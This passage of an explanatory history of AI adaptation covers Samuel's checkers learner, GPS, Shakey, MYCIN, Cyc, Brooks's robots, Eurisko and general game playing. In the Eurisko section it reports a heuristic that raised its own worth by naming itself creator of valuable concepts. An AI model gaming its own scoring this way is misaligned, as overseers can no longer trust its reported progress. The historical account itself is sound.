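The learning was fast but erratic, and Samuel identified four faults. When an opponent blundered, the next position looked unexpectedly good and the program credited its own scoring, so Samuel made it change fewer terms after a positive delta. New terms were entering too often and coming to dominate the scoring on little evidence, so he had the program add one every 32 moves instead of every eight. Because the program ignored small deltas, it tended to credit the position just before a spectacular move rather than the earlier ones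 that had set it up. Samuel let it compare scores over more moves, until delta was large enough to count. Finally, a single lucky win could pass bad scoring on to Beta, so he required a majority of wins.

Samuel had already fixed another instability. The program had been comparing new scores with old ones calculated before the latest change of weights, which made the weights oscillate. The effect resembled that of a long delay in an electrical feedback loop. He made the program rescore the old position with the new weights before comparing the scores.

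In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six, and it learned much more steadily. The two series are not strictly comparable, because Samuel chose the starting terms from the earlier results and a programming error stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's scoring for part of the second series. Unlike the rote learner, the program that learned by generalization played weak openings, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

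Samuel concluded that a program could learn to play better checkers than its author after eight or ten hours of machine time. His 1967 paper describes the programmer as "not a very good checker player", so outplaying him is weaker evidence of the program's strength. But the program had found useful weights by playing, without Samuel supplying them.

### The rules and the goal stayed outside

None of this learning involved the rules of checkers, which Samuel had required to be definite and known. He added that many economically important problems, the ones he eventually hoped to tackle, do not meet this condition.

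The program could not change the weight of piece advantage either. The method depended on this restriction because delta measures only whether the program's scores agree with one another from move to move. A scoring system that counted the playing squares on the board would always give 32, so its scores would agree perfectly but be useless. Samuel pointed out this danger in a footnote and explained that the compulsory piece-advantage term, which ties the scores to winning, prevents it.

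This is why the program needs only a reversed sign to play the give-away game. Alpha, Beta and delta would work as before, and Alpha would find new weights for the opposite goal, but the experimenter would still have to reverse the sign.

### The famous win and the later losses

Samuel's checkers program owes much of its reputation to a single game it won in 1962 against Robert Nealey, a blind checkers player. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) reports much weaker results. In a series of six games against Nealey, whom Samuel calls the US blind champion, the program drew five and lost one. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against it by mail and drew one hurried game in person. K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, beat more recent versions on two occasions. Samuel stated that the program could not outplay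 the best human players.

By then he had made its search much more efficient with alpha-beta pruning (unrelated to the players Alpha and Beta), which skips moves that cannot affect the final choice. Suppose the program has found a move worth +2, then examines another and finds a reply that brings it to −5. It can stop examining that second move, because the opponent's other replies cannot raise the move's value. Samuel calculated that looking ten moves ahead, with eight moves in each position and perfect ordering, would take about five minutes with pruning and over 1,000 hours without it. Real savings were smaller, because the program had to guess which moves to examine first.

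He also had the program learn from master play instead of its own games. It went through about 250,000 positions, chose a move in each and compared its choice with the master's. This was much faster and didn't require the program to judge its own scoring.

The old score added its terms, so it could not give control of the back row more weight when a player had lost the centre. Samuel replaced it with signature tables, based on an idea by Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT. Each table covers a small group of features and holds a separate entry for every combination of their values. Five features with three possible values each, for example, give 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, combinations. Further tables combine the results of the first ones.

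The values came from the book games. If a position had nine legal moves, each combination of features that appeared in the master's move gained eight points in its favour, one for each of the other moves. A combination gained one point against it for each move it appeared in that the master did not choose. Its value was the points for it minus the points against it, divided by their sum, so eight points for and two against would give (8 − 2)/(8 + 2) = 0.6.

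After about 173,000 book moves, the signature tables reached a correlation of 0.48 with the masters' choices, compared with 0.26 for the old scoring method, which the program had used against Hellman. By Samuel's formula, the tables rated about 74% of the alternatives below the master's move, compared with 63% for the old method. The comparison allowed almost no look-ahead, so it measures the scoring and not the strength of the whole program.

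Despite these improvements, the program never modeled a particular opponent. Samuel wrote that it treated each position as a new problem and so could not exploit weaknesses an opponent had shown earlier. He thought this hardly mattered in a game with no hidden information. An anonymous reviewer disagreed, arguing that good players form deep plans and try to detect the plans of others. Samuel accepted that this might be worth pursuing. He had noticed that good players who failed to win usually held the program in awe and made no attempt to understand it. The masters who beat it asked searching questions about it, and so were adapting to their opponent, which the program could not do.

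He did try to make the program follow a consistent strategy by doubling the influence of the two groups of features that mattered most in the current position. The results were disappointing, and he set the idea aside. He had listed the program's inability to invent new features as its first defect, but he had made no progress on fixing it. That goal, he wrote, "remains as far in the future as it seemed to be in 1959".

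### A poker program that rewrote its betting rules

Opponents are harder to ignore in poker, because they hide their cards and bluff. *Generalization Learning Techniques for Automating the Learning of Heuristics* (1970) describes Donald Waterman's draw poker program, which stored its betting strategy as an ordered list of if-then rules. The conditions included the strength of the program's hand, the size of the pot, how cautiously the opponent seemed to play and how easily he might be bluffed. The program followed the first rule that fit the situation.

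It learned by editing this list. Suppose a rule made it call a bet with a fair hand whenever the pot was large, and a trainer objected that it should have dropped out because this opponent rarely bluffed. The program could add a rule for cautious opponents above the old one, so that the new rule would apply first, or widen an existing rule to cover the new case. A person could read the edited list, and the program had more freedom than Samuel's because it could change the structure of its policy as well as the numbers in it.

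Waterman's program could also learn without a trainer. After a hand, it used the cards on the table and a set of built-in statements about good poker play to work out which bet would have been better. But it revised only its betting rules. Waterman supplied the rules of poker, the built-in statements and the list of features that the betting rules' conditions could include.

### What changed, and who adapted

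| Program | What changed? | Did the designer foresee the kind of change? | Who or what adapted? | Did it carry over to another task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEER and Shannon's machine | The player's habits | Yes | The machine | No |
| Samuel's program, 1959 | Opponents and positions | Yes | The program, with repairs by Samuel between series | No; give-away checkers required a person to reverse a sign |
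| Samuel's program, 1967 | Positions in master games | Yes | The program, using the masters' moves | No |
| Waterman's program | Cards, bets and the opponent's style | Yes | The program, using a trainer's advice or built-in statements about poker | No |

In his 1959 paper, Samuel contrasted two approaches to machine learning. One was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which he thought should lead to general-purpose learning machines. But the networks people could build at the time were far smaller than those of animals. The other was to design a system to learn only specific things. He chose the second because it was already feasible, and accepted that someone would have to reprogram the system for each new application.

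## Planning programs, expert systems and robots outside their prepared worlds, 1957–1991

In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had a program running that, unlike Samuel's, could apply the same method to many problems but did not learn. It did this by keeping its problem-solving method separate from its information about any one problem. Newell and Simon (1958) described the program in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, calling it the General Problem Solver, or GPS.

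### What GPS needed from a person

The General Problem Solver (GPS) used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked for an operation that reduced that kind of difference. If the operation's conditions were not yet met, GPS made meeting them a new goal and applied the same method to it.

The web page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces part of a trace from a logic proof. GPS had to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It first swapped the two halves, which put R in the right place but left an "if" where the goal had an "or". One rule that produces an "or" did not fit the expression. Making it fit would have meant removing much the same difference, so GPS rejected that subgoal as no easier than the one it already had. It then applied another rule, which rewrites "if not P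 then Q" as "P or Q", and swapped P and Q to reach the goal.

For each new kind of problem, a person had to write down how to represent a state, which operations existed and when each applied. The program also needed a list of the differences that mattered, a ranking of how hard they were to remove, and usually a table showing which operations reduced which differences. In their 1969 book on the program, George Ernst and Newell reported applying it to eleven kinds of task, including symbolic integration and a puzzle about a monkey that must move a box to reach bananas.

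GPS was far broader than anything Samuel or Shannon built. But a newcomer to a puzzle has the most trouble working out what the pieces are and which differences matter, and a person had already done this before GPS started. If the rules of checkers changed to make capturing optional, someone would have to edit the list of operations. GPS also never acted on anything outside its own description, so in the monkey and bananas problem, the box could not jam and the bananas could not fall.

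### Shakey's prepared rooms

From 1966 to 1972, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on a mobile robot that could face such trouble. The project's first report gave its aim as an automaton that could function independently in realistic environments. Nilsson (1984), *Shakey the Robot*, collects the project's technical reports, which openly describe how much the researchers had to arrange.

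Shakey was a wheeled cart with a television camera, a range-finder and whisker-like touch sensors, controlled by radio from a large computer. It operated in an environment that one report called "real, but contrived". The team made boxes and wedges for it and painted them red, grey or white. They avoided black, which would have given the camera more contrast, because the range-finder needed some reflected light. The walls were pale, with a dark strip at floor level so that the camera could find the edge, and the team chose floor tiles without visible markings.

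Shakey represented all this as a list of logical statements, which had 170 entries at the start of one experiment. A planner called STRIPS worked on this list, using much the same method as GPS. STRIPS described each action by the conditions it needs, the statements it makes true (the add list) and the statements it makes false (the delete list).

In an example from one of the reports, Shakey is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and door 1 joins them. The goal is to have a box in room 1. STRIPS cannot prove from its list that one is already there, so it searches for an action whose add list would help and finds "push the box through the door into room 1". Shakey must be in room 2 to do that, so getting there becomes the next goal. The action "go through door 1" would achieve it, and its conditions already hold. STRIPS then applies the two actions to a copy of the list, deleting and adding statements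 as it goes, and confirms that the final list shows a box in room 1.

### A box in front of the door

A second program, PLANEX, carried out the plan. It used a table listing, for each step, the facts that had to be true for that step and all later ones to work. After every action, PLANEX looked for the latest step whose facts were all true and did it next.

If Shakey fails to get through the door in the box-fetching plan, the facts needed for pushing the box do not hold, but those needed for going through the door still do. PLANEX therefore tries the door again. If Shakey is already in room 2, PLANEX skips to the push. If the box is in a third room, neither step will work, so PLANEX returns the problem to STRIPS for a new plan.

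The team devised a harder test, which Nilsson says they later carried out and filmed. They told Shakey to block the door between the clock room and the computer room with a particular box in the clock room. Shakey's route to the clock room led through what the team called the mystery room. While Shakey was on its way, someone put an extra box in front of the next door on its route.

Shakey's camera showed that the path was blocked. A vision routine estimated the object's size and position, named it BOX3, recorded that it was blocking the door, and assumed ("perhaps optimistically") that Shakey could push it. STRIPS had stored the original plan with blanks in place of particular rooms and doors, so PLANEX could fill them in another way without a new plan. Shakey went around through the computer room, entered the clock room through the door it had to block, and pushed a different box into place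 behind that door. STRIPS then reused four steps of the same plan for Shakey's next task, clearing BOX3 away.

This is adaptation by the running system, without a programmer's help. But Shakey's list marked only the mystery room's contents as unknown. Everywhere else, the program assumed that no new object could appear. After a bump in one of the "known" rooms, the bump routine photographed a landmark and corrected Shakey's estimate of its own position. If the vision routines located an object there, they recorded its coordinates as those of the nearest object already on the list. A new suitcase in the clock room would therefore have left Shakey with a false position for either itself or one of its boxes, and PLANEX would have kept checking its plan against that false position.

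So Shakey could cope with a blocked door, a failed action, a lucky shortcut and gradual drift in its estimate of its position. It could handle an unlisted object in one room out of seven. Shadows and reflections caused false alarms about obstacles, as did the texture of the floor tiles at steep camera angles. Shakey was also slow. Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, writes that forming and carrying out a plan took hours "on a very good day".

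Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, written at MIT between 1968 and 1970, avoided these difficulties by having no physical world. It moved simulated blocks and pyramids on a simulated table and discussed them in typed English. If someone asked for a block with another on top of it, SHRDLU cleared the top first and could later explain why. A user could teach it the word "steeple" by describing a stack of blocks. Its conversations were far richer than Shakey's commands, but only the program could move anything on the table, and its record of the table was always complete and correct.

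### Which facts survive an action?

Even a robot with perfect sensors has to update its list of facts whenever it acts. Suppose the list contains three statements:

- The box is in room 2.
- The box is red.
- Door 1 is open.

When the robot pushes the box through door 1 into room 1, a rule about pushing implies that the box is now in room 1. The rule mentions only the box's location, so in ordinary logic it does not follow that the box is still red or that the door is still open, though anyone would assume both. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. They had run into it while proving that one person could telephone another, because they had to add a statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

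The obvious repair, writing down everything that each action does not change, would require close to a thousand statements for ten actions and a hundred kinds of fact.

STRIPS dealt with this by assuming that whatever was not on an action's delete list stayed true. This convention takes little computation, but it makes the lists hard to get right. When Shakey rolled forward, the program had to change the robot's recorded position, and perhaps also a statement that it was next to some box. In the remedy Nilsson describes, action routines updated only a basic set of facts, and every other statement carried a note of the basic facts it depended on. If one of those facts had been removed, the program discarded the statement when it next looked it up.

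Stored plans could also put one object in two places at once. For example, a plan might push one object to one place and then a second object to another, with blanks for the objects. If the same box filled both blanks, the add list placed it in both locations. The original plan had involved two different boxes, so its delete list had never needed to remove the first location. The team fixed this by adding the condition that the objects must differ.

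Logicians eventually found tidier methods. In 1991 Reiter gave one for a broad class of cases, with a single rule for each kind of fact:

A fact is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true before and the action did not make it false.

Painting might be the only action that can change the box's colour. In that case, pushing the box leaves it red, and no separate statement about pushing and colour is needed. The rule applies the closed-world assumption to causes, so it works only where someone can supply a complete list of the actions that can change each fact.

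Philosophers used the term "frame problem" more broadly, for the problem of working out which consequences of an action are relevant. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, then starts on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, and the bomb goes off. A third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant. It is still listing the thousands it has decided to ignore when its bomb explodes.

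Reiter's rule does not help this third robot, because it gives the right answer about the walls but no way to decide whether the walls are worth asking about. Hayes complained that the philosophers had changed the subject, and he was right that theirs is a different problem. But their problem matters more in an open world, where nobody has cut the list of facts down to 170.

### Dreyfus and Lighthill

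The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been making a version of this point since 1965, first in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* and then in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued against the idea that a mind works by applying rules to a store of separate facts.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had used the sentence "The box was in the pen" to argue against machine translation. Readers take the pen to be a child's playpen, because boxes don't fit inside fountain pens. In a spy story, they might take it to be a fountain pen after all. A program could have a rule for spy stories, but it would need another rule to recognise them, and that rule would have exceptions too. Dreyfus argued that people escape this regress because they never start from bare facts. In his view, they have bodies, needs and practised skills, and are already in a situation where some things stand out. He compared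 success in small artificial domains to climbing a tree to reach the moon, and concluded that it was no sign of progress towards general intelligence.

Seymour Papert of MIT replied in 1968 with a memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. He accused Dreyfus of misunderstanding the technical work and mocked his suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. Events seemed to favour Papert. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 the MIT program Mac Hack beat him.

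Those replies countered Dreyfus's predictions but largely failed to address his argument, because chess is a closed environment where the question of which facts belong to the game never comes up. Dreyfus's argument also has a gap. The fact that people recognise situations without consulting rules doesn't show that no machine could recognise them. It does count against machines that work by explicit rules and facts, which most of the field was building in 1972.

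A more damaging attack came from the mathematician James Lighthill, whom Britain's Science Research Council had asked to review the subject. In his 1973 report, he approved of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but was scathing about the work on robots and general problem solving that was supposed to connect them. His main reason was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid increase in the number of possibilities as a problem grows. With eight possible actions at each step, for instance, there are more than a billion ten-step plans. He argued that programs had avoided this problem only in narrow domains where programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge.

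McCarthy answered that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start and that much of their work was on ways to avoid it, such as means-ends analysis. He also objected that Lighthill's categories left out the field's central activity, the study of problem solving independently of applications and brains. Donald Michie of Edinburgh, whose robot Freddy could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts, defended robotics in comments printed with the report and in a televised debate, but British funding still fell sharply.

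Neither reply refuted Lighthill's observation about human knowledge. GPS avoided hopeless searches because someone had specified which differences mattered, and Shakey did so because someone had given it eight well-chosen actions. Many researchers therefore put far more knowledge into their programs.

### MYCIN, cholera and Cyc

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, became the best-known expert system. It used several hundred if-then rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. In a blind evaluation in 1979, specialists rated its treatment plans for meningitis at least as highly as those of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty.

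McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems brittle, meaning that they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers originally intended. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, he wrote, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would most likely have died from the diarrhoea and fluid loss that cholera causes.

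One more rule would fix the cholera case, but not the deeper problem McCarthy described. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not death or events that take place over time. MYCIN therefore could not express "Treat the dehydration first, because it kills sooner," just as Samuel's checkers program could not express a piece that moves sideways.

McCarthy thought MYCIN could still be useful, because a doctor would know that diarrhoea needs treatment and look elsewhere for how to do it. The doctor therefore had to notice when a case went beyond what MYCIN covered. McCarthy's draft abstract *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983) argued more generally that until programs have some common sense of their own, a person has to use theirs to decide whether a program is usable in a given situation.

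Douglas Lenat, who had earlier written the discovery program Eurisko, proposed to fix brittleness by giving programs the common sense they lacked. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to encode by hand the everyday knowledge that reference books leave out, such as that people stay dead once they have died. A program whose own rules did not cover a situation could then fall back on more general ones. Lenat expected Cyc to know enough by the mid-1990s to learn most further knowledge by reading.

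The Cyc knowledge base grew to more than 20 million statements and found paying users in business and government, but people were still entering knowledge by hand decades later, and no public test has shown it handling open-ended situations as a person would. Its builders also could not keep everything in one consistent store, because both "There are no vampires" and "Dracula is a vampire" belong in Cyc. They divided it into thousands of contexts, each with its own assumptions. Using Cyc then requires selecting the right context for each case, which is close to the difficulty Dreyfus predicted.

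### Brooks's robots in ordinary offices

In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks at MIT decided that robots should not rely on a list of facts about the world at all. Shakey sensed, updated its model, and planned before it moved. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) instead describes a robot divided into activities that run side by side, each linking sensing directly to movement.

His first robot of this kind had three layers. The lowest kept it away from obstacles by treating every sonar echo as a push in the opposite direction. The next made it wander by choosing a new heading every so often, and the third steered it towards distant places it could detect. Each higher layer overrode some of the signals in the layers below, which kept running. So if a person stepped into the robot's path while it was heading down a corridor, the lowest layer turned it aside at once, without any program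 first having to detect that a plan had failed.

A later robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from desks. Its arm started to reach whenever its wheels had stopped turning, and its hand closed when something came between its fingers. The part that drove the robot up to a can sent no signal to the part that controlled the arm. Herbert kept no record of the can that could become false if someone moved it at the last moment.

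Brooks reports that his robots operated without supervision in standard office environments, where nobody had painted the furniture or chosen the floor to suit them. They could handle a clearly wider range of disturbances than Shakey, but this advance came from giving up some of Shakey's abilities. Herbert, for example, could not be instructed to block a door.

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh looks for the limits of the approach. He examines the claim, which he attributes to Brooks, that perhaps 97% of human activity needs no concepts. He defines a concept as the ability to recognise what several things have in common and to consider whether something else might share it.

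He concedes much of Brooks's argument. A player can solve a jigsaw puzzle by looking, although it seems to require thought. Whether a piece fits depends only on its edges and the gap, and a correct placement never spoils a later one. Control by immediate cues works for any task like this, where enough information is in view and actions have no irreversible consequences later.

Even then, a designer has to find the right cues. Kirsh imagines a robot that recognises doors by two opposite corners. In its building, this method identifies every door and nothing else, "as long as no new doors are introduced". The robot still relies on assumptions like those Shakey kept in a list, but they are built into its sensors, where they are harder to see and the robot cannot revise them.

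Other tasks depend on information that is not in view at all. Kirsh lists five kinds:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- preparing for events beyond the reach of the senses
- using advice or a recipe, which comes from someone else's point of view
- solving problems such as how to make room in a full refrigerator
- creative activities such as conversation, which nothing in the surroundings prompts

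Making tea for guests combines several of these. A person can pour and stir by responding to immediate cues, but has to work out how many cups to bring and how to stack the tray so that nothing falls on the way to the parlour, because looking at the kettle and tray isn't enough to settle either question.

Brooks held that consulting a memory full of concepts is too slow for most action. Kirsh replied that people choose among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds when they speak, so using concepts can be fast. In a later comment quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, Brooks objected to how critics had read him. He wrote that he had rejected traditional representations and explicit goals, but that a robot could contain partial models of the world. No robot of the period made the tea, but Toto, which Maja Matarić built in Brooks's laboratory around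 1990, recorded landmarks and used them to find its way back to places. This partly answers Kirsh's second point, but it also shows that looking at the world is sometimes not enough.

### Four answers for each system

| System | What changed? | Did the designer foresee the kind of change? | Who or what adapted? | Did it carry over to another task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | The problem, between runs | Yes | A person, by describing each new problem | Yes, to eleven kinds of task, each with a new description |
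| Shakey | A blocked door, failed actions, drift in its position | Yes; new objects in one room only | The robot, by refilling or remaking its plan | Only to other errands with the same boxes and doors |
| SHRDLU | The user's requests and a few new words | Yes | The program, within its block world | No |
| MYCIN | The patient | Yes | Fixed rules; the doctor judged whether they applied | Only after people replaced its medical rules |
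| Cyc | The subject of the question | In part, through general knowledge | Mostly the people who added statements | Yes, but people had to add knowledge for new uses |
| Brooks's office robots | Furniture, people and cans | Yes | Fixed layers reacted; Toto also stored landmarks | No |

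## Programs that were handed new rules, 1968–2016

Samuel had put off the complication of having a program learn a game's rules. One way around this problem is to treat the rules as data. A programmer writes one general program that reads a description of a game, works out the legal moves and plays. Changing the game requires editing only the description.

In 1968, the French researcher Jacques Pitrat published a paper on the first program that could be given the rules of a new game. *Regular Boardgames* (2017) traces the field of general game playing to that paper. According to *General Board Game Concepts* (2021), Pitrat's model covered two-player games on rectangular boards with no hidden information. The General Problem Solver had also worked from descriptions of problems, but a person had to add advice about which differences mattered. A game description contains only the rules, so the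 program has to find its own strategy. After chess programs became successful, Pitrat urged researchers to move on from chess to systems that could take in and analyse the description of a new game.

### Games that nobody could prepare for

Barney Pell, a doctoral student at Cambridge, argued in *METAGAME* (1992) that a program's wins were weak evidence of its own ability, because its author had usually done most of the thinking. He imagined a researcher who will soon receive the rules of an unnamed game and must quickly write a program to play it against experts, for a fee that depends on the results. Colleagues could suggest using Deep Thought, the best chess machine of the time, but that would help only if the game turned out to be chess. They could also suggest searching many moves ahead, which would help with any game, but the researcher would still need a way to score positions, and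 working that out requires the analysis he wanted help with.

Pell thought that existing learning programs had a similar weakness. In chess, a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop is valuable because it may reach the far edge and become a queen, but getting it there takes many careful moves. Two beginner programs that learn only from each other will hardly ever manage it, so neither will learn what such a pawn is worth. Most learning programs avoided this problem by studying stronger players, which did not explain how anyone had first become strong.

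Pell's remedy was Metagame, a contest in which a computer generates new games and the competing programs receive the rules only after their programmers can no longer help. He preferred a generator to human designers because programmers would have had to guess what a person might invent. He also wanted the generator to be public, so that programmers would know what kinds of game to expect but not the specific games.

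*METAGAME in Symmetric Chess-Like Games* (Pell, 1992) defined the first such class, which includes chess, checkers and the Japanese game shogi. The description of a piece gives the directions it moves in, whether it leaps, slides or hops, how it captures and what happens when it promotes. A chess knight, for example, can leap one square sideways and two forward, or make any reflection or rotation of that leap. If the description keeps only the left-right reflection, the piece becomes a shogi knight, which has two moves instead of eight. Another setting lets players put captured pieces back on the board, and another joins the board's left and right edges so that pieces can travel around it.

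In this notation, the changes that would have defeated Samuel's checkers program are small edits. Deleting a single constraint, "must_capture", makes capturing optional, and adding a direction lets a piece step sideways. Losing checkers, which reverses the goal, is one of the ready-made games that Pell lists in *METAGAME Game-Playing Workbench 2.0.0*. The notation does not cover capture in Othello, where players trap pieces between two of their own. Pell left this method out of the class of games and suggested it as an extension.

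Pell also wrote a player, Metagamer, which he described in *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (1993). The program read the rules of a game and built a scoring function from them, including a value for each type of piece.

A program can estimate rough values for chess pieces from the rules alone by counting moves. Averaged over all 64 squares of an empty board, a knight has 5.25 moves, a bishop 8.75, a rook 14 and a queen 22.75. Chess players rank the pieces in roughly the same order, although they consider knights and bishops about equal. If the left and right edges of the board are joined, the knight's average rises to 6.5, while the rook can still reach only 14 other squares. A program that counts moves would therefore give knights a higher value in the new game without human advice.

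Metagamer combined several sources of general knowledge, and Pell reports that the values it gave to pieces resembled those of experts in games people already knew. It could play a new game competitively on the first attempt, but it did not learn from experience. Pell also warned that the class of games was narrow enough that a naive but fast program might beat more sophisticated ones.

### Eurisko and the Traveller tournaments

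Pell's question of who had really done the analysis is hardest to answer for Eurisko, the discovery program that Douglas Lenat wrote before Cyc. Eurisko won a national tournament in 1981 and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) traces Eurisko's design to a problem with AM, Lenat's earlier program for exploring mathematics. AM started from sets and progressed to numbers and primes. The share of its ideas that were good then fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, because Lenat had written its heuristics, or rules of thumb, for sets, not numbers.

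In Eurisko he therefore stored each heuristic in the same form as every other concept, as a record with labelled slots. One slot held the concept's worth, up to 1,000, and another named its creator. The shared format let Eurisko apply heuristics to one another. For example, a rule for generalising an idea with too few examples could also generalise a heuristic that was too narrow to be useful.

The tournament game, Traveller, gave each player a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of warships. Each ship required about 50 design decisions, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. Lenat gave Eurisko 146 concepts from the game, such as acceleration, armour and types of gun. The program designed fleets, simulated battles between them, analysed the results and adjusted the designs. It found, for example, that armour could easily stop energy guns, and cut the worth it assigned to those guns from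 500 to 100. Lenat left it running overnight, then read the results in the morning, encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes.

After about 10,000 simulated battles, Eurisko had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit. Eurisko had found this idea in a simulation where a lifeboat survived for many rounds after the rest of its fleet had been destroyed. Eurisko's opponents typically had about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. In the first battle of the tournament, Eurisko's fleet lost 50 ships in four rounds but destroyed 19 of the opponent's 20.

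Lenat divided the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he noticed the rest and corrected errors that would have wasted much time. In one serious error, the worth of a new heuristic kept rising although it did nothing useful, because it was looking for the most valuable concepts and entering its own name as their creator.

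Sceptics suspect that even 40% is too much credit for Eurisko, since Lenat had an interest in promoting it. They argue that the make-up of the fleets largely decided the battles in advance, so anyone who simulated enough of them might have found a similar design. Many human players may also have built fleets to suit the game's story rather than its scoring. One sceptic proposed reproducing the win with standard machine-learning and evolutionary methods. Success would suggest that Eurisko had not needed to change its own heuristics, but the proposal alone does not show whether this is true.

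*TRILLION CREDIT SQUADRON Tournament Rules Modifications*, dated 4 February 1982, gives the sceptics some support. It is a draft of rule changes by Doug Housman, who ran tournaments of this kind, with comments from two reviewers. Housman wrote that, contrary to many expectations, the "Rocks" had won in 1981, not ships shaped like Star Destroyers. He blamed the rules, under which missiles weighed nothing and never ran out, some ships were statistically impossible to hit, and some games had gone on for hundreds of turns without a result.

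Housman's draft would have limited the supply of missiles and made a dice roll of 12 always hit a fighter. One reviewer suggested a change to prevent "unkillable" ships altogether. Several of these proposals would have weakened a fleet like Eurisko's. But he planned to keep using them only in consolation rounds until they became official, so the draft does not show which rules applied when Eurisko won again.

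Lenat told Johnson that the organisers changed the rules significantly and announced the final version only a week or so before the 1982 tournament. He said the program could not have found a winning fleet that quickly in the first year. Johnson attributes the 1982 win to heuristics that were by then general enough to work under the new rules. This makes the second win better evidence of adaptation than the first, although Lenat knew in advance that the rules had changed, and Johnson does not report how Lenat and the program divided the work that year.

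Accounts of the second fleet also differ. In a popular version, it destroyed its own damaged ships so they would not slow the others. Johnson's account of the second win does not include this. Housman's draft would have let players abandon damaged ships, and one reviewer wanted a fleet's agility to depend only on the ships still in the fighting area. The popular version would make sense under rules like these, but the draft does not prove it happened. After the second win, the organisers said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won again, and he withdrew.

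### A common language for rules

In 2005 the Stanford Logic Group started an annual General Game Playing competition, which put Pell's idea into regular practice. All entrants received their games in the Game Description Language. According to *Regular Boardgames*, the language can describe any finite, turn-based game without chance or hidden information, for any number of players.

A description consists of logical rules. In a simplified checkers game without kings, the rule for an ordinary move might look like this, where words that start with a question mark are blanks to fill in:

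```
(<= (legal ?player (step ?from ?to))
    (true (control ?player))
    (true (cell ?from ?player))
    (true (cell ?to blank))
    (forward ?player ?from ?to)
    (not (canCapture ?player)))
```

The first line gives the conclusion that a player may step from one square to another. The lines below it list the conditions: it is the player's turn, the player has a man on the first square, the second square is empty and diagonally ahead of the first, and the player has no capture available. Other rules define "forward" and "canCapture".

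To find the legal moves, a program looks for every way to fill in the blanks that makes all the conditions true. Suppose it is Black's turn, and Black has a man on square 11 with empty squares ahead of it at 15 and 16. If Black cannot capture anything, the program finds two legal steps for that man, 11 to 15 and 11 to 16. If another Black piece can capture, the last condition fails and neither step is legal. Deleting that condition makes capturing optional, and a program that reads the new description will play correctly from its first move.

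The language relies on the closed-world assumption, so the frame problem reappears on a small scale. A rule that only moves a man from one square to another would leave the rest of the board empty on the next turn, so the author must also write a rule that the other squares keep their contents. This is manageable in a game because the author can list everything that a move changes.

Names such as "step" mean nothing to the program. The organisers could replace them with nonsense words, which would remove the advantage of an entrant that relied on recognising checkers vocabulary.

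This generality made games harder to describe and slower to process. Sacré (2025) explains in *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* that the language has no built-in boards or arithmetic, so game authors had to define both from scratch in every game, and even changing the size of a board could require extensive editing. Logical inference was also slow. *Regular Boardgames* points out that some games could be described but required too much computation for any program to play well, so game authors often wrote simplified versions. Later extensions of the language added hidden information and reasoning about what other players know.

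### Choosing a move by playing at random

ClunePlayer, which won the first competition in 2005, took a similar approach to Metagamer. According to Sacré, it searched the description for features that could predict how well a player would do, who controlled the game and how soon it would end. It then combined them into a scoring function.

CadiaPlayer, the winner in 2007, 2008 and 2012, estimated the value of a move by playing many quick games from that point to the end, largely at random, and recording the results, so it did not need a scoring function of this kind. The method needs only the legal moves and the final scores, which the description already provides, so it suits a game that the programmer has never seen. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, calls the arrival of such methods in 2006 a shock to researchers trained in minimax, because the new search deliberately left out moves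 and still played Go much better.

The program has to decide which moves deserve more of these trial games. Concentrating on the current favourite may miss a better move that started badly, while dividing the games equally wastes time on hopeless moves. A widely used rule called UCT gives each move this score and tries the highest next:

w/s + C × √(ln t / s)

Here s is the number of trial games that began with the move, w is the number of those the program won, and t is the number of trial games played from the current position. The first part is the move's win rate, and the second is a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried. C sets the size of the bonus, and Méhat and Cazenave note that a higher C makes the program spend more time on unpromising moves.

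Suppose move A has won 36 of 60 trial games and move B has won 5 of 10, with C set to 0.4:

| | Success rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.600 | 0.106 | 0.706 |
| Move B | 0.500 | 0.261 | 0.761 |

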